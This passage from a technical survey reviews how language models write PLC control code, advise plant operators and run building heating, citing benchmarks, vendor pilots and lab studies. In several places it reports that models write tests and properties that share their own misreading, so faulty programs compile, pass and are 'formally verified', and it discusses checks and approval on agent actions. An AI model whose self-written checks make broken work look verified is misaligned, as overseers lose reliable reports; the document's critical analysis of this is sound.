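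In November 2025, Kersting and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA tested how often language models write correct control code. They wanted an assistant that could run on a company's own computers, without a cloud service. They gave each set-up the same 100 requests and compiled the code in Mitsubishi's software, with automatic repair of some failures.

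| Model | Compiled without retrieval | Compiled with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (cloud) | 56% | 87% |
| GPT-4.1 (cloud) | 38% | 73% |
| Small DeepSeek model, trained further on Mitsubishi code | 73% | 86% |
| Small DeepSeek model, as released | 23% | 25% |

The small trained model needs about 10 GB of memory, so it fits on a good laptop. It beats GPT-4.1 on these figures, but the engineers who tried both preferred GPT-4.1. The small model's programs often compiled despite incoherent logic or misused functions. The study ran no functional tests, so it can't show how many programs in any row would have worked. Every retrieval set-up used an OpenAI model to convert the text into numbers, so the 73% without retrieval is a better guide to a fully offline system than the 86%.

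The second method is compiler feedback, in which software compiles the program, sends any error messages back to the model and prompts it for a correction, usually up to a fixed number of times. Yang and colleagues' AutoPLC fixes faulty declarations first, because one undeclared variable can produce dozens of further errors. Kersting and colleagues cite a compilation rate of about 60% for AutoPLC, but a later version reached more than 90% on 914 tasks by combining retrieval with up to three rounds of correction. On the Siemens library, the rate fell from 93% to 60% without retrieved examples and to 66% without compiler feedback. But when the researchers tested 71 of the programs that compiled, only 35 passed every test case.

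The third method uses a model checker and works in a loop:

1. A language model writes the program and a list of properties based on the requirements.
2. A compiler checks the program.
3. A verification tool translates the program into a mathematical model and searches it for a way to break each property.
4. If the search succeeds, the tool returns a counterexample, a specific sequence of inputs that leads to the violation.
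5. The language model receives the counterexample, changes the program and the loop starts again, until every property holds or the attempts run out.

A counterexample is much more useful for repair than a "test failed" message because it shows which inputs caused the problem and in what order. *PLCverif* (2022) describes a widely reused tool for steps 3 and 4 that also helps engineers trace a violation to its cause.

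The best-known system of this kind is Agents4PLC, from 2024. Kersting and colleagues summarise its result as up to 68.8% verified over 23 tasks, which is easy to misread as the overall rate. Kersting and Benndorf give 68% for the 16 easy tasks and 42.3% for the 7 medium ones, and Yang and colleagues give 60.87% overall. These figures fit together if 11 easy and 3 medium programs passed, or 14 of the 23 in total.

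Model checkers also often fail on the kind of code that factories use most. In Tu and colleagues' tests, the checker reached no verdict on any of the 174 properties of programs that contained a common type of timer. Kim and colleagues rebuilt Agents4PLC with GPT-5.5 and tested it on their 100 simulated-plant tasks, limiting each round of checking to two minutes. Checking ran out of time on 69 tasks, and only 11 ended with every property verified.

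Tu and colleagues, at the appliance maker Midea and its robot subsidiary KUKA, built SemaPLC, which runs the control program as well as compiling it. It loads a test copy onto a software controller, forces the inputs to chosen values and compares the outputs with those the requirements specify. After any edit, it discards all earlier passing results and repeats the checks. In one refinery task, the setpoint should have been 500 at low flow and 2,500 when a transmitter failed. The first version compiled but gave 2,500 in both cases, and the model used the mismatch to work out what to repair. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, the average match with the reference outputs was 23 out of 100 with no checks, 44 when the system reviewed the requirements and compiled the code, and 54 when it also ran the code.

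Language models also write the expected outputs for the tests, and these are often wrong. Chen and colleagues ran 138 sets of tests that models had written from the requirements on the correct reference programs. The correct program passed every test in only 75 of the sets. This is a good reason to be cautious about commercial agents that write their own tests.

### The 2026 scores

Three benchmarks from August to October 2026 include GPT-5.5, which makes their results easier to compare.

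| Benchmark | Tasks | What counts as success | GPT-5.5's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 301, mostly short | Compiles | 97% |
| | | Same outputs as the reference at every scan | 84% |
| Tu and colleagues | 117 single program units | At least 80% of properties verified | 72% alone, 82% with SemaPLC |
| | 65 additions to existing projects | Whole project compiles | 100% with SemaPLC |
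| | | Average match with reference outputs | 65 out of 100 with SemaPLC |
| Kim and colleagues | 70 easy and medium | Completes the job in a simulated plant | 84% |
| | 30 hard | Completes the job in a simulated plant | 24.5% |

The project tasks are probably closest to an engineer's daily work, since most new code has to fit into an existing program. On these tasks, GPT-5.5's code compiled every time, but about a third of its output behaviour was wrong.

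Kim and colleagues' hard tasks involve independent jobs that compete for the same equipment, such as two requests that need one shuttle. They are also much bigger. The hard motion tasks average 128 input and output signals, compared with 9 for the easy ones, so it isn't clear how much of the drop in scores comes from coordination and how much from size. The hard tasks are solvable, since the researchers' own programs completed all of them safely. Doubling the time allowed barely changed the scores.

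Kim and colleagues separately counted safety violations, such as moving a part while an interlock forbids it. GPT-5.5's programs committed almost no violations on easy tasks, but they committed them in 65% of runs on hard motion tasks and 32% on hard material-handling tasks. Most of the runs with violations also failed to finish the job, so an engineer would have noticed that something was wrong. But 16 runs finished the job despite breaking a safety rule, and a test that checked only the end result would have passed them.

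Systems built around GPT-5.5 helped it less than their original results would suggest. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5.5 completed 61% of all runs on its own, and between 53% and 63% with four such systems (LLM4PLC, Agents4PLC, AutoPLC and SemaPLC). Chen and colleagues found differences of about one percentage point for the first three. Their own method, which writes five programs and picks the one that does best on tests it also writes, raised GPT-5.5 from 84% to 87%. Both teams had to rebuild parts of the older systems, and Chen and colleagues left out formal verification, so the comparison may be unfair to the originals. Still, a strong model avoids many of the errors that these systems were designed to catch. Retrieval is likely to remain useful for vendor dialects, which neither benchmark tests.

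Models have improved quickly. GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 2% of Kim and colleagues' runs, while GPT-5.5 completed 63% over three attempts. Models released since GPT-5.5 will probably do better, and an engineer can let them try several times. The most room for improvement is on the hard tasks.

### A pump that doesn't stop

An invented example shows how a dangerous program can compile, pass a test and be formally verified. A pump fills a tank and must stop when the water reaches a high-level switch. Electricians wire such a switch so that current flows while the level is normal. High water opens the switch and cuts the current. A broken wire does the same, so the controller can treat it as an alarm too. The signal `LevelSwitch` is therefore on when all is well. Suppose a model writes this (with the declarations left out):

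```
Edge(CLK := LevelSwitch);
IF StartButton THEN Pump := TRUE; END_IF;
IF StopButton OR Edge.Q THEN Pump := FALSE; END_IF;
```

`Edge` is a standard block whose output `Q` turns on for one scan when its input changes from off to on. The model's code is written for a switch that turns on at high water, but this switch is wired to turn off at high water.

The program compiles and passes an ordinary test, in which the pump starts with `LevelSwitch` off and stops when `LevelSwitch` is turned on to imitate high water. The start and stop buttons also work on the real tank. But when the water rises there, the signal changes from on to off, so `Edge.Q` stays off and the pump runs until the tank overflows. The pump also keeps running if the wire breaks.

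The property that exposes the error is that, at the end of every scan, the pump is off if the level signal is off:

`NOT LevelSwitch → NOT Pump`

A model checker needs only one scan to break it: `LevelSwitch` off, `StartButton` on, `Pump` on. The repair is to delete the first line and change the last one to

`IF StopButton OR NOT LevelSwitch THEN Pump := FALSE; END_IF;`

The corrected program now fails the old test, because the test tries to start the pump while `LevelSwitch` is off. A repair loop that relied on this test would put the fault back.

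Formal verification catches a fault only if someone has written down the property that the fault violates. If the only property listed is "whenever the stop button is on, the pump is off", the faulty program satisfies it, and its maker could truthfully call it formally verified. The property "the pump is off at high level" is also incomplete until someone states which signal value means high level. A model that has misread the wiring can repeat the mistake in the property, as it can in tests it writes itself.

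Kim and colleagues found a faulty program that passed verification in their rebuilt version of Agents4PLC. A gripper had to release a part onto a receiver, and a sensor confirmed when the receiver had the part. The model treated the sensor's signal as a sign that the receiver was ready, so its program waited for the signal before opening the gripper. The program passed verification because the model's properties required the same thing. In the simulated plant, the signal could come only after the gripper let go, so the gripper held the part for all 1,600 scans in all three versions of the test.

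That program accounted for all three failures among the 11 fully verified programs, which completed 37 of 40 runs. Programs with a known property violation did about as well, completing 49 of 53, so the verified programs' success is not strong evidence for verification. The comparison is weak because the two groups had different tasks, but it suggests that some of the model's properties had little to do with the job.

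People write faulty requirements as well. PLC engineers audited the 117 tasks that Tu and colleagues used and found defects in the checks for 43. They and later reviewers corrected problems that included wrong constants, contradictions and properties that are true of any program. Chang and Khan tested 30 existing programs against 275 rules that the programs' own authors had written, and the programs broke two of the rules. One program allowed an operator to set the highest alarm limit below the ordinary high limit.

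### From the simulator to the machine

Kersting and Benndorf ran generated code on a small demonstration plant that sorts coloured metal discs. Their assistant writes the program, but the engineer starts the compilation and must confirm before the software loads anything onto the controller. The plant carried out the generated sequence, but the researchers give no success rate, so this counts only as a demonstration.

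Even after giving the model the list of signals, their labels and existing programs, the researchers had to explain where the disc magazines stood, which sensor reading meant that a magazine was full, and that the belt moved to the right. The pump program lacked this kind of knowledge, which experienced engineers carry in their heads.

On a real tank, an engineer could find the pump fault in a few minutes by lifting the float with the pump running, then repeating the test with a wire disconnected. The test could also reveal faults that no analysis of the program can, such as relay contacts that have welded shut and keep the motor running after the controller switches it off. If the switch is part of a safety function, IEC 61508 sets additional requirements for the program and the tools that wrote it, which a later section covers.

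## What do language models do while a plant is running?

Language models in working plants mostly give advice. They explain alarms, find the right procedure and draft instructions, while the predictions behind the advice tend to come from other kinds of machine learning. Honeywell's Experion Cognition, launched in June 2026 with a promise of autonomous control rooms, can also change some values itself. But its trial at the petrochemical company Borouge International was a proof of concept, and Honeywell's clearest example of automatic action doesn't seem to need a language model. Researchers have let language models control a process without human approval, but only on laboratory equipment and in simulation. In simulation, the models prevented many shutdowns but were worse than an ordinary controller at holding a temperature.

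### An alarm at 2 a.m.

TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, has a delayed coker, a unit that heats heavy oil until it cracks into lighter products. One of its compressors runs on high-pressure steam. If the steam pressure drops too far, the compressor trips, the unit can shut down, and the refinery has to burn off gas in a flare. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) describes an alarm assistant at the refinery that draws on past alarms, operators' responses to them, and piping and instrumentation diagrams, which show how the equipment connects. The details of the following alarm are invented, but such an assistant would handle it roughly as described.

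At 2 a.m. the low-steam-pressure alarm sounds. The assistant retrieves the last hour of readings, which show that the pressure has been falling for 12 minutes and that boiler 2's output dropped first. It then searches the site's documents for the low-pressure procedure, the drawing of the steam lines and the records of earlier alarms from the same sensor. In three of four earlier cases, a feedwater pump had failed and operators had cut off steam to less important equipment. The assistant puts all this into a prompt, and the language model writes a short answer saying that the likely cause is the feedwater pump on boiler 2 and that the procedure is to shut off steam to two named heaters. The operator checks the pump's own reading and decides what to do.

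The language model's share of this work can be small. Control Global's *Digital Cognition fuels collaboration at Honeywell* describes a design in which one model identifies possible responses and a language model then puts them into plain words. At Port Arthur, AI models prepare material offline, and the refinery's experts checked and approved the guidance, which covers more than 300 of the coker's tags. Their approval protects well against invented procedures, but less well against matching the current problem to the wrong past event. For example, if a leaking pipe causes a pressure drop, operators could receive clearly written, approved advice for a failed pump.

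The advice changes nothing in the plant until software writes it to the control system as a command, for example to close a valve or lower a feed rate. If the operator approves that one action, a person is still deciding. A standing instruction may take effect without that approval. Control Global's *Honeywell offers virtual angels for your shoulder* (2025) covers a demonstration that year in which Honeywell's Graeme Laycock explained that an operator could tell the assistant to reduce a feed rate if a certain temperature was reached. The assistant prompts the operator to confirm the instruction. If it doesn't prompt again when the temperature is reached, the feed rate could fall hours later, in conditions the operator never considered. This would be closed-loop use, because the operator would have approved the rule but not the change itself.

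### What does Experion Cognition control?

Borouge makes plastics at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi. In June 2025 it began a project with Honeywell to create what *Honeywell and Borouge Launch AI-Powered Autonomous Petrochemical Operations in UAE* (2025) describes as the petrochemical industry's first AI-driven control room for full-scale, real-time operation. By January 2026, the companies had completed a proof of concept in live production, according to *Honeywell Powers Industry-First AI Autonomous Energy Facility* (2026). Honeywell (2026) introduced the Experion Cognition platform on 9 June and planned to start selling it in the third quarter of that year. Jim Masso, who runs Honeywell's process automation business, said that it "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but according to the same announcement, Borouge plans only to demonstrate the technology further and assess whether to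 extend it. Honeywell announced neither a permanent installation nor an order, so the Borouge project counts as a pilot.

The announcement doesn't identify the units or control loops in the trial, or give the number of actions the software took without approval. Honeywell's staff gave more detail at a user conference in Phoenix. Control Global's *Honeywell previews Experion Cognition release* (2026) explains that Experion Cognition runs beside Experion PKS, Honeywell's DCS, usually on separate level 3 computers with no internet connection. The DCS still runs the control loops. One agent looks for faulty sensors, another uses machine learning to find unusual patterns across the process, and another applies fixed rules.

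The platform also includes a small language model, which runs on a graphics processor at the site. It does much of its work before any alarm, reading written procedures and turning them into work instructions that the software can follow. Where no procedure exists, the software prompts engineers to describe one. Colin Hams, the Honeywell manager who presented the system, said that Honeywell does not generate these instructions "on the fly at runtime" because AI can be wrong. The plant's process experts verify every situation before operators can use it. The protection depends on how carefully they check, as it does with generated PLC code.

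Honeywell's example of a closed-loop action is replacing a faulty sensor reading. A sensor can freeze or drift while its value still looks normal, so no alarm sounds. Suppose a reactor has a setpoint of 180 °C and its sensor sticks at 180 while the real temperature climbs to 190. The control loop detects no error and leaves the heating on. Experion Cognition can detect the frozen value, calculate a replacement and give that to the loop. The agent never commands the heating valve, but the loop adjusts the valve using the agent's value, so a bad calculation can do as much harm as a bad command. Honeywell doesn't say that a language model makes this calculation, and an ordinary process model would suit the task better.

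Honeywell's staff have given two descriptions of how actions are approved. In Control Global's *Experion puts an expert AI assistant at each user’s elbow* (2026), Laycock says the software can "enact changes OK'd by the user", who can also pause it and review its planned actions. Control Global's *Experion updates advance modular upgrades, AI operations and cybersecurity* (2026) reports that the software can guide operators through a response or "autonomously execute approved actions". Both can be true if the plant approves a type of response in advance and the operator can interrupt it. Nobody would then have to approve each change, so a buyer should find out which actions work this way. By default, Experion has no access to Honeywell's safety controllers, so the agents should not be able to switch off a safety function.

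### Twelve minutes' warning at Port Arthur

The Port Arthur pilot began in October 2024 and has produced the most detailed results of any Honeywell site. It tests the Experion Operations Assistant, an advisory product that Honeywell (2026) put on sale in March after pilots at TotalEnergies, Chevron and other companies. Honeywell says the product uses language models to analyse site data in real time and warn operators of trouble.

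The refinery's own accounts suggest that the predictions come from machine learning other than a language model. Thomas Klein, a process control engineer at the site, said the steam model improved after the team added the pressure's volatility, rate of change, acceleration and distance from the threshold. These are typical inputs for a numerical predictor, and Control Global's *Honeywell’s predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) calls the technology machine learning. Klein also said that working with large language models was new to him, so the pilot probably uses them too, most likely in the alarm guidance.

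By November 2025, the system had predicted five pressure dips an average of 12 minutes ahead, within the target of 10 to 15 minutes. In 2026 Klein reported warnings of 10 to 18 minutes and said operators had acted on at least two. Control Global credits the early warnings with preventing compressor shutdowns but doesn't say how many. Neither account gives the number of false warnings. This is a serious gap because cutting off steam for a dip that never comes disrupts other equipment.

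Two other predictors at the refinery each reached about 75% accuracy. One forecast when the coker's drums would fill, but the team dropped it because the timing of a drum change also depends on conditions outside the model. The other predicts when the heater tubes need cleaning, and Klein sees strong potential in it. A rough forecast is more useful for this because the tubes need cleaning only every 28 to 30 days. The alarm guidance is the part of the pilot most likely to use a language model, but it has the least evidence behind it. It started in January 2026, and the refinery was still evaluating it when Klein spoke. He said it was most valuable to new operators but gave no figures. Klein had been pessimistic about AI but came away thinking there was "definitely room for it" on the coker's console, with plenty of support.

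### Emerson, ControlRooms and Schneider

In July, Emerson (2026) announced five AI agents for Ovation, its control system for power and water plants, with a launch due in the autumn. The Sequence Assistant explains why an automatic start-up has stalled and recommends a fix. A steam turbine, for example, starts in steps, and the agent finds which condition for the next step, such as a minimum oil pressure, has not been met. The Alarm Insight Agent picks out the most important alarms when hundreds arrive together. The other three agents look for equipment wear, the root causes of faults and badly tuned control loops.

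Emerson says the agents act only with human approval, so this use is advisory. It doesn't say which of the five agents contain a language model. Finding a failed start-up condition doesn't require one, because the control system already records which conditions hold. The agent saves the operator a search through logic diagrams, which Emerson says can take hours.

Cassels (2026) reports in *Emerson adds AI agents to engineering, production software* that in December Emerson added its AspenTech AVA agents to Aspen HYSYS, which simulates chemical processes, and Unified PIMS, which plans production. Neither program runs control loops, but an error in a production plan could still lead people to choose poor targets for the plant.

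The company ControlRooms launched four troubleshooting agents in September. According to Chemical Online's *ControlRooms Unveils First Agentic Troubleshooting System For Chemical & Energy Operations*, the Detect agent relies on "Large Harmony Models", which learn how thousands of process variables normally move together and flag departures. These are anomaly detection models, not language models. The Advise agent draws on procedures and engineering documents to suggest solutions, Log records operators' spoken or typed notes, and Handover drafts a summary for the next shift. A language model would suit these last three agents. ControlRooms doesn't describe any of the four as changing plant settings.

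In November, Schneider Electric and Amazon's cloud business AWS presented a system that links cloud AI to factory control. Automation World's *Schneider Electric, AWS Bridge The Gap Between Industrial Data And Factory-Floor Action* (2026) explains that AWS software distributes finished applications to machines and sites, while time-critical work stays in the factory and the existing systems keep control of the equipment. Machines therefore don't have to wait for an answer from the cloud, but an application's instructions can still be wrong. The companies demonstrated the system at a trade fair, and it has no results from a working factory.

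The table gives the basis for the benefits that these vendors and their customers claim.

| Site | Claimed benefit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Borouge, Ruwais | Up to 20% more efficiency, 20% less downtime, up to 15% lower operating costs | "Potential" indicated by the proof of concept |
| TotalEnergies, Port Arthur | 10–18 minutes' warning of steam-pressure dips | Refinery engineer's account of the pilot |
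| Chevron, site not named | Faster, more consistent responses to alarms | Honeywell's summary, without figures |
| ADNOC Gas, site not named | Less unplanned downtime | "Potential" seen in a trial in late 2025 |
| Emerson customer, not named | Cause of a stalled sequence found in seconds, not hours | One case, described by Emerson |
| Utility, not named | Costly unplanned downtime prevented | One case, described by Emerson |
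| ControlRooms customer, not named | $25 million in extra earnings by 2030 | The customer's own projection |

Port Arthur is the only site in the table with published measurements from the plant's owner. Honeywell quotes an average warning of 5 to 10 minutes for Experion Cognition, but it had given the same figure in March for the Operations Assistant pilots, so this isn't a separate result from Ruwais. Emerson names no power or water operator. ControlRooms says it is live at more than 30 plants, which suggests routine use, but some of those plants may be using only its older software. Hydrocarbon Processing's *ChemE Day 1* (2026) reports that speakers on an industry panel thought the Middle East was furthest along in adopting industrial AI and North American companies were more cautious, partly because earlier digital projects had disappointed them.

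### Letting the model close the loop

Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz at Imperial College London have run several of the experiments in which a language model controls a process. *Autonomous Industrial Control using an Agentic Framework with Large Language Models* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2024) describes the first, which used a small laboratory heater. For 40 minutes, one agent had to switch the heater off above 27 °C and on again below 25 °C. A second agent checked each command, and a third asked for a correction if the check failed.

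| Model | Correct commands, first try | Correct after checking | Time outside 25–27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 60% | 85% | 40% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72% | 90% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 99.6% | 99.8% | 49% |
| GPT-4 | 94% | 96% | 56% |

GPT-4o gave almost no wrong commands, but the temperature was outside the range for about half the run. Some overshoot was inevitable because the heater stays hot for a while after it switches off. Slow answers made this worse because the heater kept following the old command until a new one arrived. GPT-4 made only 128 decisions in 40 minutes, about one every 19 seconds. The experiment didn't include an ordinary thermostat for comparison, so it's unclear how much of the time outside the range was due to the models.

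Their 2025 study, *Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs*, did include a conventional controller, PID, which beat the language model on two heaters, one of which had a fan blowing on it as a disturbance. This may be partly because the model predicted temperatures poorly. In one comparison, the heater's equations gave 306.2 K after 30 seconds, while the model predicted 309.5 K. That error was several times larger than the temperature rise between the third second and the thirtieth, which was only about 0.5 K according to the equations. In the simulated version, the newer GPT-4o had an average error of 0.82, which was worse than GPT-3.5's. Decisions took 12.5 seconds on average in simulation, a little over a third of the time they took on the real heaters.

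The same study tested recovery planning. Each model received a diagram of a machine's possible states and had to find a permitted route from a fault back to normal operation. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini always found one within five corrections, usually in less than 5 seconds. A small Llama model succeeded on only 30% of the largest diagrams. A textbook search algorithm would find the shortest route every time, so a language model would be more useful where nobody has drawn the diagram, a case the study didn't test.

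Yuchen Xia and colleagues at the University of Stuttgart worked on a modular production system, where most commands are separate steps such as starting a conveyor. In *Control Industrial Automation System with Large Language Model Agents* (2024), software turns raw signals into a plain-language event log. Each agent controls one module and receives only the events that concern it. Xia's 2026 thesis, *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems*, reports high accuracy on 100 test cases in which an agent had to choose the right command for an event. Such tests measure whether individual commands are right, but not how well a whole production run goes. Xia concludes that the agents depend on precise digital models of the equipment and that people still need to intervene in safety-critical situations.

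### Shutdowns in a simulated chemical plant

*From Detection to Action*, a later Imperial College study conducted with researchers in Hamburg and dated 2026, gave language models a job closer to an operator's. Agents responded to faults in a simulated mixing unit and a simulated chemical reactor. They proposed a sequence of commands for the mixing unit and new setpoints for the reactor's PID loops. Fixed rules and a simulation checked each proposal before it took effect. If the agents found no acceptable plan in time, a safety fallback took over. The agents, which ran on GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, produced valid plans fast enough for both processes.

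The largest test came in November 2026, when *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) simulated a plant that turns isopropanol into about 4 tonnes of acetone an hour. The plant had eight conventional control loops, 22 alarms, standby pumps and 11 independent safety functions that could shut it down. Each of the 20 scenarios had one or more faults, such as a failed pump or a loss of cooling. The language model agents diagnosed each fault and chose operator-level actions, such as starting a standby pump or reducing throughput, but could not bypass the safety functions.

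Without agents, the plant stopped in 18 of the 20 scenarios, at an assumed cost of $399,000. With GPT-5 nano, Qwen3 8B or Mistral 7B and a check on every action, it stopped in 5 to 8 and recovered $209,000 to $265,000 of the loss. These are small models. Larger ones might do better, but perhaps not by much, because in four scenarios with a loss of condenser cooling, no single action the researchers tried kept the plant running.

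The study also compared ways of checking an action. One was to ask a language model to judge it. Another was to try the action in a simulation first. A third used fixed rules to test whether the evidence supported the action, whether the agent had authority to take it, and whether it fitted the procedures and limits. For the weakest model, Llama 3.2 3B, the choice made a great difference:

| Check on Llama 3.2 3B's actions | Plant stops in 20 scenarios |
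|---|---|
| None | 13 |
| Judgement by a language model | 15 |
| Fixed rules | 7 |

The language-model judge was worse than no check at all. A judge can do harm by rejecting good actions as well as accepting bad ones, because a fault left alone may shut the plant down. This is a strong reason to check a weak model with ordinary software rather than another prompt.

The drop from 18 stops to between 5 and 8 probably overstates what the agents would add to a real plant. The baseline had no human operator, who would have responded to at least some of the faults, and many real plants start a standby pump automatically. The simulator also paused its clock while the agents worked, which a real plant can't do. The time they take may matter little when operators have a 10-minute warning, as at Port Arthur, but it could decide the outcome of a fast fault. The simulation that checked the actions also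 used the same equations as the simulated plant, so its forecasts were more accurate than they would be for a real plant. The study is a good comparison of checking methods, but it doesn't show that agents outperform operators or conventional automation.

### The model sets the goal and the controller makes the moves

Most of the recent designs give the language model a limited role. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) calls the model a "constrained supervisory planner". The model uses the plant's documents to propose an action, and separate software checks the proposal before it is carried out. Conventional controllers then handle the fast control. This makes good use of the model's ability to interpret a procedure or an unusual request, and avoids relying on its arithmetic.

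The same division can apply to tuning. In *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026), software measures how a control loop responds and diagnoses problems such as too much overshoot. A language model then suggests new gains, which are kept only if the whole loop meets fixed criteria in a test. Checking that each gain is within range would not be enough, as explained earlier.

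With model predictive control, the language model can translate an operator's wishes into the goal that the optimizer works towards. In the simplest case, the optimizer chooses a single move *u*, such as an increase in heating, that makes this cost as small as possible:

$$J(u) = q\,(y_0 + g\,u - r)^2 + s\,u^2, \qquad u_{\min} \le u \le u_{\max}$$

Here *y<sub>0</sub>* is the present temperature, *r* the target and *g* the effect of one unit of heating. The weight *q* penalises missing the target, and *s* penalises large moves. If no limit gets in the way, the best move is

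$$u^* = \frac{q\,g\,(r - y_0)}{q\,g^2 + s}$$

Suppose the temperature is 10 °C too low and *q*, *g* and *s* are all 1. The optimizer then chooses a move of 5. If the operator asks for gentler changes, the language model might raise *s* to 4, and the optimizer would then choose a move of 2. A real controller repeats this calculation for many variables and future steps. The PID-tuning study cites work in which Qwen2.5 models wrote cost functions of this kind from plain-language goals. In that work, control of several simulated systems succeeded much more often when the models also reviewed their own output.

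The optimizer will pursue a wrong goal as efficiently as a right one. If the model wrote −0.5 for *s*, the formula would give a move of 20, twice what the gap requires, and only the limit *u*<sub>max</sub> could reduce it. Checking that the weights are positive would catch this error, but it would not catch a plausible target for the wrong product. The model should not be able to change the limits. If it can raise *u*<sub>max</sub> because an operator has asked for more output, the optimizer no longer protects against the model's mistakes.

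## Can a language model run a building's heating and cooling?

A language model can choose reasonable heating settings for an ordinary office, but the best evidence is a single winter trial in one room in Yokohama, where people checked every setting and entered it by hand. The reported energy saving was 48%, though much of that probably came from turning down the heat in an overheated office. In simulations, language models did better when they narrowed another controller's choices than when they controlled the equipment alone. In the products, they are mainly used to communicate with building staff, while an engineer or another algorithm controls the equipment.

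### Why offices are forgiving and some rooms are not

An office warms and cools slowly because its air, furniture and walls store heat, so a language model can respond quickly enough to control the temperature. Small errors are tolerable, since people complain when an office is 1 °C too cool for an hour, but nothing breaks. The local thermostats keep working if the model or its internet connection fails.

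Mistakes can do more harm in other rooms. A hospital isolation room keeps its air pressure below the corridor's so that infectious particles stay inside, and a laboratory needs steady airflow to carry fumes away. A model that slowed the fans to save energy could remove either protection even if the temperature stayed on target. Smoke-control fans and dampers must follow a fixed sequence as soon as a fire alarm sounds, so a language model should have no access to them. Data centres are a harder case because their servers can overheat within minutes of a cooling failure. DeepMind's system controlled cooling in data centres, but it did not use a language model.

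### One cycle, from readings to radiator

Suppose at 10 a.m. a program collects the latest readings from an office and turns them into text. Zone 5 is at 20.4 °C with a setpoint of 21 °C, and one of the four people in it feels slightly cold. It is 6 °C outside and should reach 9 °C by noon. Electricity costs 30 cents per kilowatt-hour now and 20 cents after 1 p.m. The program sends this text to the language model with a request for new setpoints in a fixed format, and the model returns `{"zone_5": 21.5}`.

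An ordinary program reads the number and clips it to the allowed range:

$$T_{\text{set}} = \min\big(T_{\max},\ \max(T_{\min},\ T_{\text{model}})\big)$$

With limits of 19 and 24 °C, 21.5 stays unchanged and 30 would become 24. The program writes the result to the BMS, which sends it to the local controller, and that controller opens the valve. At noon the cycle starts again, with the new temperatures and comfort reports in the prompt.

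Clipping limits an error but can also hide it. If the model answered 68 in Fahrenheit (20 °C) when the software expected Celsius, clipping would set the room to 24 °C instead of 20 °C. It is safer to reject an out-of-range value, keep the old setpoint and alert someone. The software also needs a rule for missing answers, such as returning to the normal schedule.

### Six weeks in a Yokohama office

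*Office-in-the-Loop* (Sawada, Mizuno and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which the equipment maker Mitsubishi Electric tried using a language model to run the heating and cooling in a real office. The room measured 322 square metres and had seven heating and cooling units. The trial ran for a total of six weeks between 15 January and 8 March 2024. Thirty people took part, with about 19 present on an average day. The outdoor temperature averaged 8.4 °C, so the trial provides little evidence about cooling.

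Every two hours, software sent GPT-4 the temperature near each unit, the current setpoints, the outdoor conditions and an estimate of power use. The software also sent comfort reports on a scale from −3 (cold) to +3 (hot), and the results of GPT-4's earlier settings that day. The researchers chose the two-hour interval because the room responded slowly. In one version of the system, a second model, GPT-4V, described a floor map that showed where people were and which areas were warm.

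GPT-4 answered each prompt ten times, and the software used the most common setting because individual answers were unreliable. In a preliminary test with four imaginary rooms and a cooling target of 22 °C, GPT-4 assigned more cooling to the room at 19 °C than to the one at 23 °C. It ranked the rooms consistently in only about 30% of the trials.

The prompt also gave GPT-4 an allowed range, such as 18 to 26 °C. This is weaker than clipping because the model can still output a setting outside the range. The main safeguard was that people checked the settings and entered them manually. This was therefore advisory use, although the paper says the AI determined settings "autonomously". The study counts as a pilot because the office was in normal use.

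The researchers compared GPT-4 with the units' automatic mode fixed at 23 °C, the office's standard winter setting. The discomfort score measures how far the comfort reports were from 0, so a lower score is better.

| Control | Electricity per day | Saving | Discomfort score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic mode at 23 °C | 82.4 kWh | – | 1.18 |
| GPT-4 | 42.9 kWh | 48% | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 with floor map | 53.6 kWh | 35% | 0.87 |

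The version with the map cost $3.62 a day to run and saved 29 kWh, so it would have lost money wherever electricity cost less than about 13 cents per kilowatt-hour. Newer models are far cheaper, which mostly solves this problem.

Mild weather doesn't explain the savings. When Sawada and colleagues used a regression to adjust for outdoor temperature and occupancy, the saving for GPT-4 without the map rose from 39 to about 50 kWh a day, which suggests that GPT-4's days were roughly 1.6 °C colder than the baseline days. The adjusted figure is less reliable than it looks, though, because the regression assumes that a one-degree change in outdoor temperature has the same effect on consumption under every type of control. The paper reports that the automatic mode's consumption barely changed with the weather except on very cold days.

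The main weakness is the baseline, a constant 23 °C, which is warm for winter and easy to beat. On 7 March, GPT-4 began with setpoints of 20 to 22 °C and by 4 p.m. had switched off four of the seven units. An office manager could have done much the same with a lower setpoint and a rule for switching off units in warm areas. The study tested neither, so its results don't show how much of the 48% required a language model. There is also very little baseline data. GPT-4 ran without the map on 13 days, and the published averages are consistent only if the automatic mode ran on about five.

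The comfort results have gaps as well. Few people sent reports early in the morning, and in some areas often nobody did. Without the map, GPT-4 could switch off the heating where people were sitting if none of them had sent a report, which may partly explain why that version used less electricity. The paper thanks the members of Mitsubishi Electric's own innovation centre for taking part, so at least some of the people rating their comfort were the researchers' colleagues.

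The team later ran the recorded data through newer models. The middle half of a model's ten answers still typically spanned about 2 °C. When the prompt asked for a reason based on the data, a single answer from Gemini 2.0 fell within 0.5 °C of its ten-answer average more than 90% of the time. One answer can therefore replace ten, which makes the model cheaper to use, but consistent answers can still give the wrong temperature.

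### Giving the model a numerical partner

Earlier simulations had suggested that language models are mediocre at direct control. Sawada and colleagues cite one in which ChatGPT cut a virtual office's energy use by 16.8%, while reinforcement learning cut it by 24.1%. In another, GPT-4 roughly matched reinforcement learning but did worse than model predictive control. More recent designs therefore give the language model a smaller role.

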